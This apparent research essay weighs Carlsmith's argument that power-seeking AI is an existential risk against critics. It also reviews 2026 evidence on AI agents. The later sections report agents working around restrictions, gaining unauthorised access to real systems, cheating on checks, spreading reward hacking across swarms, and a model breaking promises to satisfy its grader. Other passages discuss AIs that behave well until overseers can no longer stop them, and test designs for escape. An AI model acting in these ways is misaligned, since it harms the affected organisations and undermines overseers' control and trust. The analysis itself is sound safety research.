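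How often systems will have long-run aims is an open question, and the example uses 50% only to keep the arithmetic simple. In an earlier version of the list, Carlsmith calls this step a weak point in the classic arguments, which often assume that an AI will care about the entire future. In 2025 he still saw no strong commercial case for AIs with unlimited time horizons, but he thought some tasks require fairly long ones, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. An AI might also acquire long-run aims by accident, for instance if it took "avoid harm" to include harm in the distant future.

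### The couch potato

Garfinkel's example of a couch potato, who understands that power is useful but prefers to play video games, challenges the view that planning and awareness lead naturally to power-seeking. Part of the objection concerns the definition. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel warned that the word "objectives" makes readers picture an active, single-minded agent, although the definition applies equally to a lazy one.

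Garfinkel compared the resulting picture of alignment to strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object and trying to balance them so that it stays still. If one rocket is slightly out of place, the object flies off. On this picture, building a couch potato sounds almost impossible. But Garfinkel doubted that real couch potatoes stay on the sofa because of a delicate balance, or that a small change in what they want would make them start grabbing power.

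This is a good criticism of how people use the definition. If someone counts planners with little drive when estimating whether planners will exist, but imagines only highly driven ones when estimating how hard planners are to align, they have switched to a stricter definition halfway through. The remedy is to consider planners with little drive when assessing every premise.

The couch potato is evidence against the premise, and requiring long-run aims doesn't clearly exclude him, since he may well hope to be comfortable in 20 years. He stays at home because he lacks a sufficient incentive, and Garfinkel says that strict short-sightedness is not the reason.

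Carlsmith replied that the real task is to build something as harmless as a couch potato that also greatly outperforms people at science, strategy or hacking. Greater ability could make power easy enough to gain that even someone lazy would find it worthwhile. But he conceded that excellent scientists can be like couch potatoes in many ways, so it isn't hard to imagine making a system better at science without much affecting its interest in power.

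The concession matters more because Carlsmith sets a low bar for capability. He notes that a system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, seems much less dangerous and could be about as useful for curing cancer. His reply is stronger for systems that are superhuman at many things, although he adds that specialized systems can be dangerous too, since one skilled only in biology might design a new virus.

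### The fire exit

Garfinkel also offered a case that breaks the link Carlsmith expects between faulty objectives and power-seeking.

Suppose developers use human feedback to train an AI not to kill its overseers and not to walk through doors marked "FIRE EXIT". They give negative feedback for anything close to violence, and the AI comes to rate all violent plans very badly. But the training building has only one fire exit, so the AI learns to avoid that door rather than fire exits in general. In a new building, it sometimes walks through a fire exit, but it remains as peaceful as before.

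Carlsmith called this a useful type of example. The AI's fault is giving too little weight to a rule about how to behave, and it is much less clear why such a fault would make power useful. He suggested that the link may be stronger for objectives about achieving outcomes than for objectives about following rules. His 2021 framing deliberately covered both, and he thought he should have distinguished them more clearly.

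An AI could meet a stricter definition and still not use violence. It could have a long-run aim that power might help it achieve, such as keeping a hospital supplied for ten years, but also a strong inhibition against violence. Since the alignment-difficulty premise is about power-seeking, an AI whose only fault is using the wrong doors counts as a success. If developers can easily build useful systems like it, the premise is false under either definition. Carlsmith accepted that it might be better to ask directly how hard it is to prevent power-seeking, without first asking how hard it is to get every objective right.

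The example also gives optimists reason for caution. The AI generalised well about violence but badly about doors, presumably because it had received varied feedback on violence but had seen only one fire exit. The dispute is over whether an aversion to seeking power would generalise as well as the aversion to violence did.

Garfinkel thought that a system trained with consistent feedback against coercion would try to conquer the world only if that feedback failed on an enormous scale. But Carlsmith said that an AI that had learned not to murder people might get around the rule, for example by putting them into cryonic storage. He also said that developers can't penalise everything that resembles power-seeking, because they want useful systems to keep running and gather information.

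Carlsmith was more worried about training that rewards good behaviour produced by bad motives. An AI trained to do science might come to want to learn as much as possible, see that people would stop it if it seized laboratories now, and behave well until they could no longer stop it. All the feedback would be positive and would reinforce the motives behind the good behaviour. This story requires planning, awareness and an aim that reaches beyond the end of training, so it becomes more probable as the definition gets stricter. Carlsmith acknowledged that the story is quite specific and said he would feel much better if he knew it would never happen.

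Garfinkel illustrated the remaining disagreement by comparing trousers with planes. Anyone could make exploding trousers by pouring gunpowder into the pockets, but no sensible way of making trousers leads to explosions. Planes, however, crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it. Garfinkel considered it an open question whether an AI that kills everyone is more like exploding trousers or a crashing plane. Carlsmith thought many people expect it to be more like the plane because power helps planners get what they want. He thought the outlook is much better if this assumption is false.

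### Does building a planner require understanding it?

If Wallace is right that building APS systems goes together with understanding their goals, the knowledge that makes the timelines premise true will also make the alignment-difficulty premise less probable. In his review, which Carlsmith published in December 2021 in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Wallace also doubted that developers would teach AI its goals through anything as crude as training data.

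AlphaGo fits this view fairly well. Its engineers wrote the search procedure and specified what counts as winning, so they didn't have to guess its goal. Large language models fit it badly because developers choose the size of the network, the data and the training method, but the rest emerges from training. Researchers still disagree about how far ahead a model plans when it writes a rhyming couplet. Carlsmith pointed out in 2021 that the ability to create machine-learning systems often far exceeds the ability to understand them, and that developers can train larger ones without that understanding.

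The success of such models weakens Wallace's suggestion as it applies to similar systems. He could reply that these models don't yet plan or understand power in the required sense, and that building a system that does will take new ideas. A stricter definition makes this reply more plausible.

A stricter definition can make alignment look easier. Suppose alignment has a 60% chance of being difficult if developers build APS systems through training they don't understand, and a 10% chance if they build them using a theory of how planning works. If training alone is enough in 90% of futures with APS systems under a loose definition, the average is 55%. If it is enough in only half of such futures under a strict definition, the average is 35%. Whether a strict definition raises or lowers the probability overall depends on whether the stronger tendency to seek power in systems that meet it outweighs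 their builders' greater knowledge.

Wallace's point challenges the premise rather than the definition, and even if he is right, it answers only part of Carlsmith's case. Understanding a system's goals would help with the maze, where developers need to discover that the AI is looking for green arrows. It would help less with the boat race, where the designers chose the reward themselves and could have known exactly what the AI was after, but failed to foresee what pursuing it would involve.

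Carlsmith also compares AI with other technologies. It is easier to build a plane that flies than one that flies safely in all conditions. Knowing why planes fly was necessary for making them safe, but people also learned a great deal from crashes. He thinks people have much less room to learn this way with AI systems that may actively resist correction.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

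Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that power is useful for most goals, which would support the premise with little need for a demanding definition. Thorstad argues that these results don't show that a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity, which the power-seeking argument requires.

He concentrates on a model that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. An agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward. The model measures the power of a state *s* as:

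Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) ÷ *γ*) × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can get from *s* if it acts as well as possible, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. *γ*, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1. Power is roughly how well placed an agent is to get what it might want in the future.

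Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power in most cases. They defined "most" by shuffling the rewards among the states and counting the arrangements in which this holds. In a simplified version, a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room where it can settle in any of three places. If these four final states have different rewards, shutdown gets the highest one in a quarter of the possible arrangements, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other three quarters.

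Thorstad raises three problems with Turner and colleagues' theorems. First, the theorems concern avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, which is far less than disempowering humanity. Second, even an agent with a harmless goal, such as saving whales, wants to be well placed to achieve it. Third, Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but they don't prove it.

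The second problem is that counting options can lead to absurd results. We could replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Dreamland has more options than the room, so by the same theorem most arrangements of rewards favour going there. Either developers could make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all its states are much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what agents will do.

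Thorstad's third problem seems to me the most serious, because it would apply to any counting argument. We can infer little about what an agent will do from what it would do if someone shuffled its values. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do increases the number of bad arrangements of his values without making him any more dangerous.

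Garfinkel had made a similar point with a toy car that can switch its engine on or leave it off. Switching it on makes far more journeys possible, so doing so would serve most goals. But if people consistently give the car negative feedback for switching it on, it will soon learn to leave the engine off. Allowing finer adjustments of speed multiplies the possible journeys again without making the training harder. The car doesn't plan, so it isn't an APS system, and Garfinkel was unsure how much planning would change the result.

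These criticisms seriously weaken the theorems as evidence about real AI, but they do less to weaken Carlsmith's premise, because he presents his version of instrumental convergence as an empirical claim and doesn't derive it from a count of possible goals. Bales and colleagues point out that what matters is whether power would serve the goals that future systems actually have. They apply the same standard to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose doubts about some forms of instrumental convergence rest on a model in which an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Developers don't choose goals at random, and this can either strengthen or weaken the case for instrumental convergence.

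Thorstad's formulation may also be stricter than Carlsmith's argument requires. If it means that each agent must seek enough power to disempower humanity, it excludes cases where many systems each gain a little. Carlsmith's premises are about power-seeking in aggregate, and in his replies to Garfinkel he gave substantial weight to misaligned systems around the world gaining power in different ways over a few years, without any coordinated rebellion.

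Thorstad also challenges the less formal argument that misaligned systems will seek power. He accepts that some misalignment is likely, but points out that a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned without threatening anyone. To test a more worrying case, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused, giving good moral reasons.

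This is some evidence that language models won't follow instructions so literally that the result is disastrous. It is weak evidence about what they will pursue because, as Carlsmith stresses, an AI can understand perfectly what people want without wanting it too. Experiments on whether training makes models seek reward for its own sake give more direct evidence about what they will pursue.

Thorstad's objection targets the alignment-difficulty and power-seeking premises, and redefining APS systems doesn't answer it. He concludes that the argument needs more substantive assumptions about how AI systems work, how they learn and what they want. A defender could write such assumptions into the definition, for example by counting only systems that value some goal so highly that it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. Those systems would be very likely to seek power if they had the chance.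 But Thorstad could then ask why anyone should expect developers to build them, and the defender would need the same evidence about training to support the first two premises instead.

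## Do today's language-model agents meet the definition, and what follows for the estimate?

Whether any AI of late 2026 is an APS system depends partly on what counts as the system. A company that uses Claude Opus 5.5 to write software is using a trained network, a program that runs the network in a loop with tools and instructions, and often many copies working at once. These differ in what they can do and how they behave.

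### The model, the agent or the fleet

The network by itself fits the definition worst. It contains the knowledge and most of the skill, but it has no task until someone gives it one, and the same network can draft a eulogy for one customer while it repairs a database for another. Its tendencies also vary with the setting. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models act on what they think a grader wants. It treats this as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, because a model may answer casual questions out of habit but reason about graders when a task resembles its training.

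A language-model agent fits the definition better than a language model alone, since it has an objective and the means to carry out a plan. The agent also includes any safeguards around the model, so removing them creates a different system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the results apply to a system that ordinary customers cannot use.

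METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had worked together through a shared message board and reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A fleet of agents might therefore match the best human organisations at some task before any single agent does.

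Fleets of agents can also behave worse than their members do alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. The agents could cheat to pass an automated check and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated if the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

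A forecaster should therefore use the same unit for every premise. If the estimate takes capability from the fleet, one agent's good behaviour isn't enough to show that the fleet will behave well. The comparison below uses the single agent, the unit most of the evidence is about.

### The three conditions, read loosely and strictly

| Condition | Loose reading | Do the best agents meet it? | Strict reading | Do the best agents meet it? |
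|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | It beats individual experts at one narrow task that would have brought power in 2021 | Probably, at designing and interpreting AI experiments | It almost fully automates a whole field, and does the work better than the best people | Not on the public evidence |
| Agentic planning | Treating it as a planner predicts what it does during a task | Probably, though the predictions are imperfect | Its own predictions of results determine what it does, even in unfamiliar situations | Not established |
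| Strategic awareness | Knowledge of its own circumstances affects some of its plans | Yes, at least where grades are concerned | It plans with a good model of power over companies, governments and the public | Not established |

Carlsmith's definition is close to the loose reading on capability and somewhere between the two on planning and awareness.

The answers in the table come from different systems. The result on AI experiments is for Claude Opus 5.5, the clearest test of whether a planning description predicts behaviour used a much smaller open model, and the best evidence of reasoning about grades comes from OpenAI's models. Someone who is 80% sure that a given agent meets each condition can't be 80% sure that it meets all three unless the conditions always go together. If the conditions were independent, the figure would be 51%. The newest models tend to be both more capable and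 more aware of their circumstances, so the conditions probably aren't independent and the right figure is probably between 51% and 80%.

The best candidate for meeting the definition is Opus 5.5 paired with a coding agent to do AI research. It would be hard to choose experiments well without predicting their results. The model also contains a great deal of information about power, but it may not use this information in its research, because choosing training data doesn't involve reasoning about money or shutdown. It still seems reasonable to count the information toward the definition if the model would use it when a plan required it.

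In ordinary use, the three conditions seldom operate together. An agent repairing a login page may plan carefully, but the job brings little power and gives the agent no reason to think about gaining any. The conditions come closest to operating together in security tests, where an agent uses hacking skills over many steps and can gain access to other computers. But breaking into a computer does not show that an agent is better than the best human hackers.

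The best agents probably already count as APS systems on the loose reading, but none does on the strict reading, where they fall short most clearly in capability.

### Already here, impossible or just ahead

Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that "existing AI agents already satisfy many of these prerequisites", referring to his lists of the agency and motivation an AI needs before it will seek power. Neither list requires an agent to outperform the best humans at anything, so someone can agree with him and still deny that any APS system exists.

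For readers who reject even this, Carlsmith argues that companies are trying to build such agents. A customer may want an AI that can design and run a new experiment, finish a week-long programming project or manage a company. To do any of these, an AI has to make plans, act on them, keep to them and care at least a little about the outcome.

Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that language models cannot plan by themselves. This is a stronger objection to calling the model an APS system than to calling the agent one. A coding agent tests the program it has written and tries again if any tests fail, so it already has a way of checking the model's suggestions. Even if the model only guesses, the agent as a whole may choose between guesses based on their results.

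Others doubt that language models have goals. On this view, a model trained on human writing imitates people who have goals, and an agent that works hard to finish a task is only playing the part of a diligent employee. Carlsmith's definition doesn't depend on settling this, because it requires only that attributing a goal to the system predicts its behaviour, and actions taken while playing a role can still do real harm. The doubt does matter for the later premises, because a goal that belongs to a role may disappear when the instructions change, which would make a sustained pursuit of power less likely.

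Some forecasters place the threshold in the near future. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 review gave a median date of 2030, put the chance of APS systems by 2035 at 60% and thought any estimate below 30% was unreasonable. The title of Mowshowitz's article on METR's findings at Anthropic refers to "potential RSI in 2027", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. An AI that could do that without human help would almost fully automate AI research, so it would meet a strict capability condition in at least one field.

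This last view is compatible with Carlsmith's, because agents could already plan well enough to meet the planning condition and still be a few years short of the required capability. Both views conflict with the claim that language models can't plan. If that claim is right, more capable models won't be APS systems either unless something else in the agent does the planning.

### What happens if the first two premises are true?

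A reader who concludes that APS systems exist may raise Carlsmith's 65% for the timelines premise to 100%. If the other five figures stay the same, the estimate rises from about 5.1% to 7.9%. If the reader also takes sales of agents as proof of the incentives premise and sets it to 100%, the estimate rises to 9.9%.

That is valid only if the systems of 2026 are the kind Carlsmith had in mind when he gave the remaining probabilities. His 40% for alignment difficulty and 40% for disempowerment were not estimates for agents that barely meet a loose definition.

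The constructed example with three possible futures shows how large the error can be. Learning in 2026 that loose systems exist rules out the 10% of futures in which no system qualified. That raises the chance of strict systems from 65% to about 72% (65% ÷ 90%) and the estimate to 5.7%.

The loose definition gives the same total, about 5.7%. The first two premises are now certain, but alignment difficulty stays at about 23%, so the calculation is 23% × 65% × 40% × 95%.

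| What the reader concludes in 2026 | Timelines | Incentives | All six premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed since 2021 | 65% | 80% | 5.1% |
| Strict systems exist | 100% | 80% | 7.9% |
| Strict systems exist, and there are strong incentives to build them | 100% | 100% | 9.9% |
| Only loose systems exist, and the outlook is otherwise the same | 72% | 80% | 5.7% |
| Only loose systems exist, but strict ones now look 95% likely by 2070 | 95% | 80% | 7.5% |

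All the rows use the strict definition and keep Carlsmith's values for premises 3 to 6. The last row may be the most realistic. Someone who in 2021 expected the first weak APS systems around 2050, and sees them in 2026, has good reason to expect stronger ones well before 2070. But that person has changed their forecast of future systems, and should defend the change with evidence about the pace of progress, not just by labeling an existing product "APS".

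Current sales justify raising the incentives figure to 100% only for the kind of agent now being sold, which finishes a task and stops.

### Does early arrival make alignment harder?

Carlsmith's later probabilities cover APS systems that arrive at any time up to 2070. If they arrive early, those probabilities may be too low.

Kokotajlo used early arrival to argue that Carlsmith's 5% had to be too low. If APS systems have an X% chance of arriving by 2035, and a catastrophe has about a 50% chance of following if they do, the risk from early arrival alone is about half of X%. Kokotajlo expected Carlsmith to accept that X was at least 10. That would make the risk at least about 5%, which matches Carlsmith's entire estimate before counting anything that happens after 2035. With Kokotajlo's own figure of 60 for X, the risk is about 30%.

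The 50% figure needs justification. Kokotajlo argued that early arrival would leave little time for alignment research, for governments to take the problem seriously, or for warning incidents. He also expected developers to move quickly from the first APS systems to much stronger ones by scaling up the same methods. He conceded that early systems would be no more inclined than later ones to deceive people or want power, but he thought early arrival would mainly make them more likely to succeed if they tried.

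Carlsmith did not accept the 50% figure. He replied that methods that could produce some APS systems by 2035 might not quickly produce systems far better than people at almost everything. He expected warning incidents in any case, and thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot.

If today's agents meet only a loose reading of the definition, researchers can study real planners before the dangerous ones exist, and early arrival could even help. Kokotajlo's argument is strongest if the dangerous systems follow soon after. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is some reason to expect that they will.

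Having less time for research could easily outweigh the correction for weaker systems. In the table's fourth row, raising alignment difficulty from 40% to 60% would increase the total from 5.7% to about 8.6%. This is close to the careless update's figure, but it rests on a claim about research time that others can check and dispute.

### Agents that work around restrictions

Agents' conduct gives some evidence about alignment difficulty, since developers are already trying to build systems that are useful and stay within limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four ways in which Claude models failed to do so:

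- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. The model left the name and contact fields empty and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

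Most of the actions were what Anthropic calls persistence. When Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed, it found a way around the obstacle instead of stopping. The tasks were often ordinary, such as searching the web or filling in a form. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but it turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. It also thought clearer instructions about what the model was allowed to do might have prevented some of the failures.

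The October review is a collection of cases, so it does not show how often agents behave this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers more serious failures, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. Anthropic found four such incidents and nothing else as severe.

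A rate of misconduct means little unless one also knows how often the agent had the chance to misbehave. The rate of four in 481 million is low, but few of those transcripts can have offered a comparable opportunity. The rate was far higher in AISI's test of Mythos 5, where the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and the testers had left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and that these actions affected real people and organisations.

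In the four earlier incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, so it might have attacked because it thought the targets weren't real. Anthropic tested this by editing one of the transcripts to make it clearer that they were. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Confusion about whether the targets were real therefore can't fully explain the attacks.

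Reports from the public suggest that most failures are milder. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, sorted by a language model. About 43% involve overeagerness, 6.6% unauthorised access and 1.4% misuse of credentials. The model rated 41% of the incidents as negligible and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they do not show how common misbehaviour is, because people rarely post about an agent that did its job.

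### How often do agents cheat?

The security company Gray Swan tested 20 models under controlled conditions. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model's agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

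| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Developers evidently have some control over cheating, since companies with similar technology get very different results, and the cheating rate of Anthropic's models fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5.

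This is modest evidence against the alignment-difficulty premise, since some of the most capable models are also among the best behaved. However, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Even a low rate of cheating may be too high for some purposes, because an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs would cheat about 8,000 times in a million similar tasks.

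Correcting agents one at a time may not be enough either. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled as rejected in the record. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat later on a new problem with an empty record: 70% did, compared with 32% of those that had seen no submissions.

### Doing what the grader wants

A model can behave well because it has the goals its developers intended, or because it expects good behaviour to score well. The two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. Højmark and colleagues told them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

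In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. The first set described an automated grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If the model aims only to do what its developers want, the first copy should be more honest, whereas if it aims to satisfy the grader, the second copy should be.

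The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. A late version broke its promise in 87% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so in 40% and 24% of runs, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on.

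Tests on something as trivial as programming style showed a similar trend. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly chose the style it thought the grader preferred over the one it thought users or developers preferred. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users' and developers' preferences and didn't mention the grader, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

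This supports Carlsmith's worry that training can reward good behaviour for the wrong reasons. The usual remedy for a faulty objective is to add training cases where that objective leads to bad behaviour. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will also score well on the new cases, so there is no bad behaviour for training to correct.

The experiment does not show that the AI products of 2026 behave this way, because companies give them safety training before release. It is also consistent with Gray Swan's low cheating rates. Safety training could lower the cheating rate either by replacing a model's interest in the grader with better motives or by teaching the model that graders dislike cheating. Only the first change would make the model trustworthy when it thinks nobody is grading it.

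### Is any of this power-seeking?

Carlsmith's idea of power includes computing resources and access to other people's systems. By that standard, an agent that breaks into a server to finish an exercise has gained a little power in a way nobody intended. But his argument is about systems that gain power people can't take back. Most of the evidence concerns much smaller incidents, so counting every broken rule as power-seeking makes the fourth premise look nearly proved.

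An agent can break into a system to complete a task without seeking broader control, so it helps to ask what it does with its access once the task is over. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, the models kept working on the exercise they had been given, though in some cases they tried to stop the task. They did not coordinate with other agents or hide the evidence. The agents that METR investigated did coordinate, but they were still trying to beat a benchmark's scoring system.

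Reward-seeking is also different from power-seeking. A model that seeks a high score can get one by meeting the grader's criteria, without controlling anything. A more capable system could seek both reward and power. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a system might try to seize control of the process that assigns rewards, or might score well only to protect some other goal until the grader can no longer control it. In both cases, the danger depends on what the system could gain by taking control.

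Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for a model that pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model, influencing an evaluation or steering a human colleague. A model that influences evaluations could affect which systems a company deploys, and that influence would outlast the task. These cases are better evidence for the power-seeking premise than a deleted file is, but none comes close to causing a trillion dollars of damage.

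### Can weak systems show how strong ones will behave?

A weak agent may never try to take over the world because it has good motives, or because it has no chance of success. Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do. Societies use both to prevent crime when they teach children that stealing is wrong and lock doors. If nobody robs a bank, we still don't know how many people would take the money if the vault were open. Similarly, the absence of takeover attempts by weak agents doesn't show what they would do if they could succeed.

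Both kinds of control restrain today's agents, but option control will weaken as agents become more capable. The response to the 2026 incidents also relied partly on option control. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests, and Anthropic turned it off in its own. These precautions are sensible, but they don't change what the models would do if they had access.

An agent's good conduct is evidence that it would never seize power only if an agent willing to do so might have behaved differently. Suppose an agent is either steadfast, and would never seize power, or an opportunist, and would do so if its chance of success were above 50%. A forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that it is an opportunist. If the agent's actual chance of success is close to zero, it will behave well whichever kind it is, so a year of good conduct should leave the forecaster's estimate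 at 40%.

Now suppose a company tests the agent with a smaller temptation, such as an unguarded password that it could use without being caught. A steadfast agent leaves the password alone 99% of the time and an opportunist 70% of the time. If the agent leaves it alone once, the probability that it is an opportunist falls from 40% to 32%. After ten independent tests with the same result, it falls to about 2%. But if an opportunist can recognise every test and behaves as well as a steadfast agent in each, the probability stays at 40% however many tests the company runs.

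Good conduct by current agents is better evidence about how more capable systems will behave if the agents had a real opportunity to misbehave and did not think anyone was watching. It is also better evidence if the more capable systems are trained in similar ways, since a new method could produce different motives. Even then, an agent that resists a small temptation might not resist a large one, just as someone who would never shoplift might still take a chance to rule a country.

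Misconduct by weak agents may not persist in more capable ones. An agent that deletes the wrong file may have misunderstood its instructions, and a more capable successor might not make the mistake. Greater capability is less likely to help when an agent understands the rule and breaks it anyway. The o3 version that broke its promises is an example of this, because it sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning before choosing to satisfy the grader.

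Højmark and colleagues suggest that researchers could use their method to study other tendencies. For example, they could train one copy of a model on documents implying that an attempt to escape control would fail, and another on documents implying that it would succeed, then give both the same opportunity to escape in an isolated environment. If the second copy tried to escape much more often, that would suggest that expecting to fail had been restraining the model. If both copies behaved equally well, that would be more reassuring than ordinary good conduct, provided the model believed the documents and did not recognise the test.
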